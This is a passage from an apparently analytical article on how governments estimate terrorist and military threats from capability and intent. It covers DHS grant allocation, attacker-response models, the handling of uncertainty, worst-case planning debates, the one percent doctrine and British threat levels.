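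The committee found no DHS risk analysis, except for natural disasters, that was yet adequate to support the department's decisions. Officials at the Department of Health and Human Services had already declined to rely on DHS's assessments of biological and chemical terrorism, partly because they received a finished report and couldn't change its assumptions to see how the results changed.

### How DHS has described its method since 2010

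DHS still describes its main terrorism grants as based on risk, but in terms that don't commit it to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. The Congressional Research Service's *State and Local Homeland Security* quotes a description of the Homeland Security Grant Program as "a suite of risk-based grants". DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 Homeland Security Grant Program* (2026) invites applications for $1.064 billion, of which $584 million is for high-risk urban areas that FEMA identifies "based on terrorism risk". According to HSToday's *FEMA Announces $1.5B to Empower Communities to Prevent Terrorism*, FEMA announced that funding for the grants follows both "identified risk and core national security priorities".

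A 2025 dispute over a federal funding programme tested how far the word "risk" limited how DHS and FEMA could allocate money. The programme's allocations are supposed to reflect assessed risk, but a FEMA memo had changed the calculation so that "sanctuary jurisdictions receive only the minimum funding required by the statute", as quoted by Courthouse News. These jurisdictions are states and cities that limit their cooperation with federal immigration enforcement. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the states that sued had lost between 11% and 79% of the funding they had expected. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that DHS and FEMA had cut more than $233 million in total from eight states and the District of Columbia.

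In December 2025 a federal judge, Mary McElroy, ruled the cuts unlawful. She pointed to their conspicuously round amounts, and *Decision in State of Illinois v. Noem* (2025) quotes her as writing that "no plausible, rational formula could produce this result". She did not have to decide whether threat, vulnerability and consequence should be multiplied, added or weighted, because the cuts didn't fit any such rule. Even a crude formula has the modest advantage that people outside the department can check whether officials followed it.

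### Modelling the attacker's best response

Cox proposed a two-level model as an alternative. The analyst works out how the attacker would respond to each possible defence, then chooses the one that leaves the smallest loss after that response.

Suppose a successful attack would cause $100 million in damage at a port and $60 million at an airport. An attack on an unguarded site always succeeds, and each guard at a site lowers the chance of success there by 5 percentage points. The defender has 16 guards. The attacker can see the guards and picks the target with the larger expected damage.

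With no guards in place, the attacker prefers the port. An analyst who bases the threat on that preference gives the port a threat of 1 and the airport a threat of 0, and sends all 16 guards to the port. She predicts a loss of 0.2 × $100 million = $20 million. But the attacker then switches to the airport, which the two-level model takes into account, and the loss is $60 million.

| Guards at port and airport | Expected loss at port | Expected loss at airport | Attacker's choice |
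|---|---|---|---|
| 16 and 0 | $20 million | $60 million | Airport |
| 13 and 3 | $35 million | $51 million | Airport |
| 11 and 5 | $45 million | $45 million | Either |
| 8 and 8 | $60 million | $36 million | Port |

The best division is 11 and 5. It limits the expected loss to $45 million even if the analyst has misjudged which target the attacker prefers, because the loss is the same at both.

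A third stage can represent what happens after the attack, such as a power company rerouting electricity around a damaged substation. The model deals with the problem of the two pumping stations because it measures what the whole network can still deliver. The National Research Council recommended such models to DHS, particularly for long-term investment in infrastructure. It noted that students at the Naval Postgraduate School had already carried out more than 100 studies of power grids, railways, water supplies and other networks, using public data and ordinary office software.

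The models also require information that may be harder to get. The analyst has to know how much each guard reduces an attack's chance of success, which few agencies have measured. She also needs a complete list of targets, because the limit of $45 million no longer holds if the attacker notices an unlisted, unguarded stadium where an attack would cost $80 million. McGill and colleagues try to make such lists complete by pairing each part of a site with each type of attack. Their example combines six kinds of target with eleven kinds of attack and marks 27 of the 66 combinations as relevant.

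Assuming that the attacker sees the defences and responds perfectly can also waste money. If a group will attack the airport however well it is guarded, perhaps because one of its members works there, the defender would do best to put all 16 guards there, for an expected loss of $12 million instead of $45 million. McGill and colleagues use a less extreme assumption, in which attackers are more likely to choose targets that offer them more but don't always choose the best one. Their approach requires an estimate of how strongly attackers respond to differences between targets.

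A two-level model like this one also assumes that there will be an attack. That is enough for deciding where to put guards the government already employs, but to decide whether to employ them, the government also has to estimate the probability of an attack. The 16 guards reduce the expected loss from an attack by $55 million, from $100 million to $45 million. If there is a 2% chance of an attack each year, they are worth up to $1.1 million a year, and if the chance is 0.2%, they are worth up to $110,000.

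## How should uncertainty be carried through the product?

Analysts who put numbers on capability and intent usually multiply two best guesses and report one result. How far they can trust it depends on whether those guesses are most likely values, medians or means. Suppose an actor's capability is 0.5, and an analyst is 90% sure that its intent is 0.001 a year but sees a 10% chance that it is 0.2. The most likely intent, 0.001, is also the median. Multiplying it by capability gives a threat of 0.0005, or one successful attack in 2,000 years. The mean intent is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209, which gives a threat of about 0.0105, or one successful attack in 96 years.

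The mean is about twenty times the median because it includes the unlikely case, which barely affects the median. If intent in that case were 1 instead of 0.2, the mean threat would rise to about 0.05 and the median would stay at 0.0005.

When capability is uncertain too, multiplying mean capability by mean intent still gives the mean threat, as long as the two are independent. Multiplying medians or most likely values may not give the median or most likely threat. An expert's "best guess" may well be the most likely value rather than the mean, so the analyst has to ask which one the expert meant.

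### What the mean leaves out

The analyst in the example thinks the true threat is either 0.0005 or 0.1, and 0.0105 is neither. For a forecast of a single event, this doesn't matter. In its 2006 assessment of bioterrorism, DHS divided an attack into 17 stages and asked experts for the probability of each possible outcome at each stage, with a range around it. Its computers then drew 500 sets of probabilities from those ranges for each of 28 biological agents. A committee of the National Research Council proved that most of this work was unnecessary, in the National Academies' *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*. If *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on are the uncertain probabilities of the outcomes of an event, and *f*₁(*d*), *f*₂(*d*) and so on are the chances of *d* deaths after each outcome, then

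chance of *d* deaths = E[*x*₁] × *f*₁(*d*) + E[*x*₂] × *f*₂(*d*) + …

Only the means of the uncertain probabilities appear. The committee advised DHS to ask for single probabilities and skip the ranges.

The ranges start to matter when the same unknown probability applies year after year. If the threat were known to be 0.0105 a year, the chance of at least one successful attack in ten years would be about 10%. With the analyst's two possibilities, the average number of successes is the same, but the chance of at least one is about 7%, because the successes are concentrated in the case where intent is high. After one success, she should be 96% sure that intent is high and put the chance of another the next year at nearly 10%.

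The spread also shows how much better information is worth. Suppose a successful attack would cost $200 million and a defence costing $1 million a year would stop every attack. The mean expected loss is $2.1 million a year, so the defence is worth buying. But there is a 90% chance that the expected loss is only $100,000 a year, less than the defence costs. If the government could find out the actor's intent first, it would buy the defence only when the expected loss was higher than that cost. Its average cost, including expected losses, would fall from $1 million to $190,000 a year, so it should be willing to pay up to $810,000 a year for the information.

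### Intervals, simulation and logarithms

*Uncertainty and Variability Analysis in Multiplicative Risk Models* (Rai and Krewski, 1998) reports that risk analysts were already moving in the 1990s from single estimates, often deliberately cautious ones, to whole distributions. Engineers call carrying uncertainty from the inputs through to the result "propagating" it. Suppose an analyst thinks that an actor's capability lies between 0.2 and 0.8 and its intent between 0.001 and 0.1.

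The simplest method is to multiply the two lowest values to get a lower limit for the threat, and the two highest to get an upper limit. The threat then lies between 0.0002 and 0.08, a 400-fold range, because capability is uncertain by a factor of 4 and intent by a factor of 100. These limits hold even if capability and intent depend on each other. But they don't show which values inside the range are likely, and the threat reaches a limit only if both terms are at their lowest or both are at their highest.

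Simulation shows how likely the different products within the range are. The analyst first decides how likely each value of capability and intent is. A computer then draws one value of each at random, multiplies them, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the analyst treats equal ratios as equally likely, so that intent is as likely to fall between 0.001 and 0.01 as between 0.01 and 0.1. With enough draws, the median product is 0.004, the mean is about 0.009, and the middle 90% of products run from about 0.0004 to 0.036. If capability and intent are linked, the computer can draw them in pairs that reflect the link.

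The third method needs no computer. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, and when independent quantities are added, so are their variances (a variance is the square of the standard deviation). In base-10 logarithms, capability covers a width of 0.60 and intent a width of 2. The variance of an evenly spread quantity is its width squared, divided by 12:

variance for capability = 0.60² / 12 ≈ 0.03

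variance for intent = 2² / 12 ≈ 0.33.

The total is about 0.36, and its square root, the standard deviation, is about 0.60. If the logarithm of the product follows a bell curve, 90% of the distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the middle, which is a factor of about 9.8 either way. Dividing and multiplying the median of 0.004 by 9.8 gives a 90% range of 0.0004 to 0.039.

| Method | Lower end | Upper end | Upper ÷ lower |
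|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (all possible values) | 0.0002 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Simulation (middle 90%) | 0.00044 | 0.036 | 81 |
| Logarithms (middle 90%) | 0.00041 | 0.039 | 96 |

The last two rows differ slightly because two evenly spread terms don't add up to an exact bell curve. The fit improves with more terms. A product of many independent quantities tends to be lognormal, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve (University of Texas at Austin, *Lognormal Distribution*). The method is exact when each term is lognormal, and *Uncertainty Analysis in Multiplicative Models* (Slob, 1994) gives formulas an analyst can work through on a desk calculator.

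The logarithmic method also shows that most of the uncertainty comes from intent, which accounts for 0.33 of the total variance of 0.36, or about 92%. If the analyst learned that capability was exactly 0.4, the threat could still be anywhere from 0.0004 to 0.04, a 100-fold range. If she learned instead that intent was exactly 0.01, the threat would lie between 0.002 and 0.008, a 4-fold range. Variance is only one way to compare inputs, and *Measuring Uncertainty Importance* (Borgonovo, 2006) warns that an analyst's conclusions can depend on which measure she picks.

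### RAND's comparison of American cities

In 2004 DHS gave $675 million to 50 urban areas that it thought were at high risk of terrorism. In *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (2005), RAND, an American research organisation, examined how to estimate each area's share of the risk when experts disagreed about the threat.

It compared two simple indicators, population and density-weighted population (population multiplied by population density), with a detailed model. The firm Risk Management Solutions had built the model for insurers to estimate the losses from 37 kinds of attack on particular targets. The model came with three expert outlooks on the threat. In the standard outlook, the chance of at least one large attack by al-Qaeda within a year was 33%, with a 10% chance that al-Qaeda would use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The enhanced outlook raised these figures to 40%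 and 20%. The reduced outlook kept the chance of a large al-Qaeda attack at 33%, but set the chance of al-Qaeda using those weapons to zero and ruled out attacks by other foreign groups.

The disagreement affected some cities' estimates far more than others'. New York's expected deaths ranged from 221 a year in the reduced outlook to 401 in the enhanced one, which is less than double, while Jersey City's ranged from 0.004 to 5.

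RAND combined the three outlooks into one set of city shares, chosen to keep underestimates small, rather than picking one outlook or averaging them. Whenever an outlook gave a city a larger share than the combined estimate did, RAND squared the shortfall, and it chose the shares that made the sum of these squares as small as possible. One shortfall of 20 percentage points therefore counted twice as much as two shortfalls of 10. RAND focused on underestimates because they can lead to deaths. But the shares have to add up to 100%, so raising one city's share leaves less for the others.

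New York gained most from this rule. It had received 7% of the grants, with 7.6% of the combined population of these areas. Its share of the estimated risk was 38% by density-weighted population and 67% in RAND's combined estimate. Thirty-two cities had almost no risk in the combined estimate. If DHS had divided the money in proportion to that estimate, those cities would have shared less than $70,000, and Pittsburgh, which had received about $12 million, would have got $53. RAND didn't propose this as a grant formula, because the best use of the money also depends on how much risk each dollar removes.

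Nobody can observe the true risk, so RAND tested the estimates against simulated values. It started from the insurance model's figures and multiplied or divided each city's risk by a random amount, drawn from a log-uniform distribution, up to a maximum factor. It ran 5,000 trials for each of seven maximum factors from 1 to 100. When the maximum was 10, New York's simulated share of the risk ranged from 2.8% to 96.1%. RAND then measured how far each estimate fell short of the simulated values. The combined estimate had the smallest errors on average, and density-weighted population came fairly close. Plain population did little better than shares drawn at random.

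The combined estimate had an advantage in this test because RAND had built it from the same model that generated the truths. RAND therefore ran a second test, in which the truths varied around density-weighted population. That indicator did best when the truths stayed within a factor of 5, and beyond that it and the combined estimate had similar average errors. Both tests assume that one of the two starting points is roughly right. The good performance of density-weighted population is the more useful result, since anyone can calculate it from a census. However, it can't reflect new intelligence about a group's plans, and RAND recommended detailed models for decisions that depend on such intelligence.

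### Weak evidence and small threats

An assessor who lowers a threat's score because the evidence for it is thin is treating uncertainty as low probability. Suppose an agency puts two groups' intent at 0.05. It has watched one for years and is sure that the figure lies between 0.04 and 0.06. It knows the other from a single informant, and the figure could be anything from 0.001 to 0.2. Multiplying the second group's score by a "confidence" of 0.3 gives 0.015, which implies that this group is less likely to attack than the first, though the agency has no evidence for that. RAND points out that assessments of terrorists' motives and abilities can be too low as well as too high. An agency that marks down every poorly understood group will also tend to stop studying them, so it won't find out which ones it has underrated.

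A weak report should change an estimate less than a strong one. Suppose 1% of similar groups are planning an attack, and a report suggests that this one is. If such a report is 40 times as likely when a group has a plan as when it doesn't, the chance that this group is planning an attack rises to 29%. If the source is poor and the report is only 3 times as likely, the chance rises to 3%.

When evidence is reassuring, weaker evidence should leave a higher estimate. Suppose the chance that a group intends violence starts at 20%, and an informant reports that the group has given up violence. If such a report is ten times as likely when the group is peaceful as when it is not, the chance falls to 2.4%, but if it is only twice as likely, the chance falls to 11%. Multiplying that 11% by a confidence score of 0.3 would wrongly cut it to about 3%. It is safer to report the estimate and the confidence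 in it separately.

### Distributions built on guesses

Even a distribution can overstate how much anyone knows. In the simulation above, the analyst assumed that equal ratios of capability and intent were equally likely. If she had assumed that equal differences were equally likely, with the same limits, the median would have been 0.022 instead of 0.004, and the mean 0.025 instead of 0.009. She probably has no evidence for preferring either assumption, and making 10,000 random draws doesn't add any. *Uncertainty Estimation Cheat Sheet for Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a guide for aerospace engineers by Britton, Al Hassan and Ring, opens with an anonymous warning that "Uncertainty analysis itself is uncertain, therefore, you cannot evaluate it exactly".

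The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) made the same complaint at length, criticising models "with fidelity far exceeding existing data". Five members of its committee gave an example in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008): disease models that required figures nobody had measured for any of the agents, even anthrax. They wrote that the resulting detail created an illusion of precision.

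Ranges around the inputs also can't reveal a mistake in the formula. If a group that has carried out one attack has a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each further one before the authorities stop it, the group should average ten successful attacks. The committee found that DHS's formula gave 1.25. DHS (2008) replied that the supposed errors were misunderstandings, apart from one that had not affected the results. It added that a much simpler analysis had confirmed 75% to 80% of its ranking of the agents. DHS meant this to defend the elaborate model, but it also suggests that the simpler analysis would have been enough for most of the ranking.

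Parnell and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that multiplying many small probabilities makes serious threats look negligible, and that the method would have dismissed an attack like that of 11 September 2001 as insignificant. Any narrowly defined scenario has a small probability because there are so many others. If there is a 2% chance of an attack and 1,000 equally likely ways to carry it out, each way has a probability of 0.002%, but together they add up to 2%. Analysts could miss the threat if they judged the scenarios one at a time.

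### Choosing without an agreed distribution

RAND drew on work by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes about cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. They recommend looking for a decision that turns out tolerably well across a wide range of possible futures, even if it isn't the best for any single estimate. RAND compares this to the statistician Leonard Savage's rule of keeping the largest possible regret small, where regret is how much worse a choice turns out than the best choice would have in the same circumstances.

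Suppose a successful attack by the same actor, whose threat lies between 0.0002 and 0.08, would cost $100 million. Guards cost $1 million a year and would stop four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. Rebuilding the site costs $5 million a year and would stop them all. The table shows the yearly cost of each choice, including expected losses, in millions of dollars.

| True threat | Do nothing | Hire guards | Rebuild |
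|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.004 | 0.40 | 1.08 | 5.00 |
| 0.08 | 8.00 | 2.60 | 5.00 |
| Largest regret | 5.40 | 0.98 | 4.98 |

An owner who goes by the mean must decide which distribution is right. If the mean threat is 0.009, doing nothing is cheapest, at $0.9 million against $1.2 million for guards. If it is 0.025, guards are cheaper, at $1.5 million against $2.5 million. An owner who goes by regret hires guards in either case, which costs about $0.3 million a year more on average than doing nothing if the lower mean is right.

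The regret rule needs no probabilities, but it needs limits on the threat, and those are guesses too. If the threat could not exceed 0.01, doing nothing would be the cheapest choice across the whole range. Guards start to pay for themselves when the threat passes 0.0125, or one successful attack in 80 years. The owner can ask the experts whether they think the threat is above or below that figure, which is easier to answer than a request for a full distribution.

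## Should planners assume the worst about intent?

Some planners assume that an adversary will use whatever capability it has, instead of estimating its intent. This sets intent to 1, so threat equals capability. This approach, called worst-case planning, ranks actors by capability alone.

US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara defended the approach in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), saying that planning against nuclear attack had to be "conservative in all our estimates of both a potential aggressor's capabilities and his intentions". He didn't believe that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would keep enough weapons to retaliate whatever the Soviet Union intended.

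McNamara could say this because he already had those weapons. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200, and he estimated that 400 would kill over a third of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Most planners have less to spend and more than one possible enemy, so they have to decide which ones to prepare for.

### Can governments know each other's intentions?

In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), the political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that great powers can't reach confident conclusions about each other's intentions. He examines the evidence that other scholars think governments could use and finds all of it unreliable. He summarises his reasons in a Belfer Center policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

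Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force, and they have reasons to lie about them. An aggressor may pretend to be peaceful so that its victims relax, and a peaceful state may pretend to be aggressive to scare off attackers. A state's political system doesn't show whether it plans to attack either, according to Rosato, who thinks democracies are no more peaceful than other states. Even knowing a state's goals isn't enough, because a state that wants only security may decide to get it by eliminating a rival. Historians with access to the archives still disagree about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or domination.

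He thinks behaviour is little better as a guide to intent. Great powers rarely disarm enough to prove that they are peaceful, and the governments at the 1932 World Disarmament Conference could not agree which weapons were offensive. Even a correct judgement of a state's intentions may become outdated, because its leaders can change their minds or be replaced.

Glaser, Kydd and colleagues responded to Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015). Rosato later extended his argument in a book. According to the publisher's summary, he finds mistrust even where historians have seen trust, as between Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and between the Soviet Union and the United States at the end of the Cold War.

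Even if Rosato is right, it doesn't follow that planners should set intent to 1. An insurer can't confidently predict whether a particular house will burn down, but it still sets a premium. A planner who knows nothing that distinguishes one state's intentions from another's should give every state the same intent figure, and any figure above zero will then rank them by capability. With an intent of 0.1, states with capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 score 0.09 and 0.05, the same order as with an intent of 1. The figure affects how much to spend on defence, and ignorance alone is no reason to choose the highest.

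### Possibility and probability

*Dueling Realisms* (Brooks 1997) argues that realists disagree about this without always noticing. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz assume that the mere possibility of conflict makes states prepare for it. Other realists, whom Brooks calls "postclassical", assume that states respond to how probable conflict is, and that this probability depends on geography, technology and economic pressures as well as the balance of military power. Brooks places Walt, whose theory of threat includes distance and intentions, in the second group.

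Brooks finds three reasons for the neorealist view. War can destroy a state, so being unprepared is extremely dangerous. Nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and those intentions may change. And a state's own defences are its only real assurance against attack. He replies that these reasons do not force a rational government to plan for the worst. Failing to match a neighbour's forces doesn't always lead to war, so a government might reasonably accept a small risk when defences are expensive. The neorealists have simply assumed that states won't do this. Brooks leaves open whether the assumption usefully describes how states behave.

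The two groups also give different advice about the economy. Neorealists put military security first whenever it conflicts with economic growth. But a state's future forces depend on its future economy, so Brooks points out that this means choosing security now over security later. If heavy military spending cuts a country's growth from 3% to 2% a year, after thirty years its economy will be about a quarter smaller than it would have been, with that much less to spend on defence. The Soviet Union put military strength first until the mid-1980s and then reversed its priorities.

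Worst-case reasoning can also lead to war. A government that assumes a rising power will attack once it is strong enough has a reason to attack first. Brooks notes that a government that reasons from probability would attack first only if later aggression was fairly likely, because a preventive war is itself costly and risky.

### What a limited budget buys

Suppose actor A has capability 0.9 and intent 0.01, while actor B has capability 0.5 and intent 0.4. The product is 0.009 for A and 0.20 for B, so B is about 22 times as great a threat. A planner who assumes the worst sets intent to 1 for both and ranks A first, at 0.9 to 0.5.

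Suppose also that a successful attack by either would cost $1 billion, and that a government has $60 million a year to spend, enough for one of two defences. One cuts A's chance of success from 0.9 to 0.3, and the other cuts B's from 0.5 to 0.1. A worst-case planner expects the first to save $600 million a year and the second $400 million, and so defends against A. If the estimates of intent are right, the true annual savings are 0.6 × 0.01 × $1 billion = $6 million for the first, a tenth of what it costs, and 0.4 × 0.4 × $1 billion = $160 million for the second.

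The table gives the expected loss from both actors together, in millions of dollars a year, for different levels of intent.

| Intent | Defend against A | Defend against B |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.01, B 0.4 (best estimates) | 203 | 49 |
| Both 1 | 800 | 1,000 |
| A 1, B 0 | 300 | 900 |
| A 0, B 1 | 500 | 100 |
| Largest regret | 400 | 600 |

Brooks suggests that neorealist states may be following a "minimax" rule, choosing the option with the smallest maximum loss. Here that option is defending against A, which has a maximum loss of 800, compared with 1,000 for defending against the other actor. Defending against A also has the smaller maximum regret, 400 compared with 600, as long as either actor's intent could be anything from 0 to 1.

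The answer changes if the planner knows even a little about intent. Suppose she is sure that A's intent is no higher than 0.2, twenty times her best estimate, and that B's is between 0.2 and 0.6. Defending against A then has a largest regret of 240 and a maximum loss of 360. Defending against B has a largest regret of 40 and a maximum loss of 240, so both rules now favour it. McNamara himself spoke of the worst "plausible" case, which allows limits of this kind.

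The time needed to build forces is a better reason to take A seriously. Suppose the defence against A takes eight years to build and then lasts for thirty, and that each year there is a 2% chance that a hostile government with intent 0.4 will permanently take over A. A's average intent over those thirty years is about 0.15, and the defence is worth its cost whenever intent is above 0.1. A planner can therefore justify building it without assuming that A is certain to attack. If she can afford only one defence, she should still choose the one against B, provided B's intent stays at 0.4.

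The risk of a fatal error is also a good reason to worry about A, but planners should count it in the estimate of consequence. If A's attack would do more than about 22 times as much damage as B's, A has the higher expected loss even with an intent of 0.01. Setting A's intent to 1 as well would exaggerate the danger a hundredfold. A defender of worst-case planning can reply that expected loss is an average, while a country can be destroyed only once. That may justify spending more than the expected loss to protect against A, but it doesn't show how much more.

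### Planning without naming an enemy

In 2001 the US Department of Defense adopted a "capabilities-based" model, which resembles worst-case planning but concentrates on how an adversary might fight rather than on who it is or where the war would be. The department's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* said officials could not know which countries or groups would threaten the United States decades later, but could anticipate what an enemy might be able to do. Before the review came out, DVIDS's *QDR Must Assess Different Risks, Official Says* reported a defence official's examples, which included terrorism, ballistic missiles, cyberwarfare and efforts to keep American forces out of a region.

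According to the Strategic Studies Institute, a US Army research body, American strategists had already begun moving from threat-based to capabilities-based methods in the early 1990s, after the Soviet Union's collapse left them without an obvious enemy to plan against.

The approach works well when several possible enemies would use the same weapon. Suppose A and B both rely on one kind of missile, and a missile defence would cut each one's chance of success by 0.3. The defence would save 0.3 × (0.01 + 0.4) × $1 billion = $123 million a year. The saving would be the same if the analyst had mixed up which was hostile, because it depends only on the sum of their intents.

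But the planner still needs that calculation to decide whether to buy missile defences or better protection for computers. The review acknowledged that resources are finite and that officials would have to make hard choices among risks. If they choose without considering how likely anyone is to use each capability, they treat every kind of attack as equally likely.

USNI News' *Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (2015) calls capability-based planning intellectually lazy because it spares planners from studying a real adversary. Robert Gates moved away from it as Secretary of Defense. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Threats or Capabilities?* quotes him as wanting forces for "real threats, posed by real-world adversaries, with real limitations". The limitations matter because planners working from a list of capabilities can imagine an enemy that has all of them, and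 few real enemies do. Gates's approach has a weakness too, because weapons built for today's enemies may stay in service for decades after those enemies have changed.

### The one percent doctrine

In November 2001 the CIA told Vice President Dick Cheney that Osama bin Laden had met Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the September 11 attacks. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1% chance the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to "treat it as a certainty" when deciding how to respond. The journalist Ron Suskind describes the briefing in *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) and read the passage aloud in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*.

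There was little doubt about al-Qaeda's intent two months after the attacks. The 1% was the chance that it was getting the capability, so Cheney was assuming the worst about capability. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) describes a broader version of the doctrine, which also treated the mere suspicion that a country or group had hostile intentions as certainty. Officials who apply both versions to the same actor set both terms of the formula to 1, and no evidence about the actor can lower the result.

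A small probability can justify a large response without any such rule. Suppose a nuclear attack would cost $2 trillion and some action would certainly prevent it. If the chance of an attack is 1%, the expected loss is $20 billion, so the action is worth taking at any price below that. Someone who treats the attack as certain would pay up to $2 trillion. The doctrine therefore changes the decision only for actions that cost between $20 billion and $2 trillion. Questioning the scientists would cost far less than $20 billion, but a war could easily fall within that range.

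Jeremy Waldron, reviewing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2008) in the London Review of Books, reports Sunstein's objection that the doctrine takes too little account of the costs of responding. These include "substitute risks", new dangers that the response creates. Waldron's example is Iraq, which the United States invaded to remove the chance that Saddam Hussein would give terrorists weapons of mass destruction. He turned out not to have any. The war killed tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and tied up so many American troops that the government could no longer have used force on the same reasoning elsewhere.

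The doctrine of treating a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty can contradict itself. If an invasion meant to remove the threat has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe of its own, officials must treat that catastrophe as certain too, and so they would have to both invade and not invade. The doctrine also gives them no way to set priorities. Officials with a hundred separate 1% suspicions should expect about one to be true, but they would have to respond in full to all of them.

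Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) points out that the Bush administration did not react to every 1% threat as though it were certain. Officials must have chosen among threats on some other basis, and the doctrine gave them no way to explain their choices.

### Do worst-case estimates drive arms races?

Critics of American nuclear policy in the 1960s and 1970s thought that worst-case planning had driven the arms race. They argued that the United States always expected too many Soviet missiles, built enough to meet an even larger threat, and so forced the Soviet Union to build more. Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested the first of these claims by comparing 51 newly declassified American forecasts, taken from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by 1972. Each forecast gave a range, and the table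 uses its midpoint.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Forecasts that were too high | Average forecast ÷ actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 0.74 |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 0.91 |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 0.77 |

In 42 of the 51 cases, the Soviet Union deployed more than the top of the forecast range. The forecasts were even less accurate if the missiles the Americans already knew about are excluded. The number of intercontinental missiles grew by about three times as much as forecast, and the number of submarine-launched missiles by about twice as much.

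The forecasts were too low partly because Americans had assumed that Soviet aims were modest. Many in Washington believed that a country needed only enough missiles to destroy a few cities, so the Soviet Union had no reason to build many more. In 1965 McNamara said there was no sign that the Soviet Union wanted a force as large as America's. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* describes a similar belief among the officials responsible for national intelligence estimates, who doubted that the Soviet Union could realistically hope for decisive superiority. McNamara publicly recommended worst-case planning, but his own department's forecasts were mostly too low.

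The 51 forecasts come from about ten years of statements by the same department about the same build-up, so they are not independent tests. They also leave out the "missile gap" around 1960, when Americans expected far more Soviet intercontinental missiles than existed. Wohlstetter answers that Americans underestimated Soviet medium- and intermediate-range missiles by roughly as much in the same period. That is a fair reply about the total number of missiles, but only the intercontinental ones could reach most of the United States from Soviet territory.

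Later American estimates of Soviet missile forces were too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) reports that in the mid-1970s the Soviet Union was adding about 500 warheads a year to its intercontinental missiles. Some American intelligence projections put the total as high as 14,000 by the mid-1980s, although ten years at that rate would have added only 5,000. In a summary of the article, Podvig concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what these missiles could do. So Wohlstetter's evidence disproves the claim that American planners always overestimated, but it doesn't show that they usually underestimated.

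Wohlstetter also questioned whether high estimates lead to more weapons. *Rivals, But No "Race"* notes that McNamara decided against a large missile defence for American cities because he expected the Soviet Union to have enough missiles to overwhelm it. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States spent heavily on air defence partly because it had underestimated how soon Soviet missiles would make such defences obsolete. Planners who assume the worst may therefore spend less on defences if they expect a threat too large to stop.

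Paul C. Warnke, a former defence official, replied in 1975 without disputing Wohlstetter's figures. His grandson, Paul S. Warnke (2019), recounts the argument in *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*. The elder Warnke compared the two countries to apes on a treadmill, each copying the other. When the Soviet Union moved towards missile defences in the mid-1960s, the United States built its own and put several warheads on each missile to get past the Soviet defences. Wohlstetter's forecasts counted missiles and bombers, so they would not include the extra warheads. Two sides can also prompt each other to build more weapons even when both estimate the other's forces correctly.

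An essay in the CIA's *Watching the Bear* argues that American estimates almost never considered how American policy affected Soviet forces and intentions. Worst-case planning has the same flaw. If a government's new weapons frighten a neighbour into becoming more hostile, as in the security dilemma, a planner who has already set the neighbour's intent to 1 will record no change.

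## How do national terrorism threat levels use capability and intent?

Officials who set a national terrorism threat level consider terrorists' capability and intent, but they combine the two by judgment. Britain and Australia used to describe their levels in those terms, and both now describe them by how likely an attack is.

### How Britain sets its level

The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC) sets the level for the United Kingdom as a whole. According to MI5's *Introduction to Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC)*, JTAC brings together staff from 16 government departments and agencies, and its head reports to the director general of MI5. MI5 sets a separate level for Northern Ireland-related terrorism, independently of ministers.

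*Terrorism and national emergencies*, a government web page, defines five threat levels. "Low" means an attack is highly unlikely, "moderate" that it is possible but not likely, "substantial" that it is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future. The definitions give no percentages. The scale measures only likelihood, so "severe" does not describe the harm an attack would do, and a stabbing counts as much as a bombing.

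MI5's *Terrorism threat levels* lists four factors that analysts consider: the available intelligence, which is often fragmentary; terrorists' capability, judged from intelligence and previous attacks; their intentions, including the sorts of target they might choose; and the timescale. MI5 gives no weights or formula, and the four would be hard to multiply. Unlike capability and intentions, "available intelligence" describes how much the analysts know, so a low score for it would reduce the product even if the threat were large.

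JTAC raised the level from substantial to severe on 30 April 2026, after a stabbing in Golders Green, in north London. The Home Office's *Threat level increase following antisemitic terror attack* (2026) defines "severe" as meaning an attack is highly likely in the next six months. The Home Office said the level rose partly because of the stabbing and partly because the threat from individuals and small groups had been rising for some time.

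### The scale Britain used in 2005

An earlier British scale, dating from June 2003, came much closer to Singer's formula. Officials defined its seven levels by capability and intent. The definitions appear in the *Report into the London Terrorist Attacks on 7 July 2005* (2006) by the Intelligence and Security Committee, the parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies.

| Level | Capability and intent | An attack is |
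|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No capability and/or no intent | Very unlikely |
| Low | Little capability and/or intent | Unlikely |
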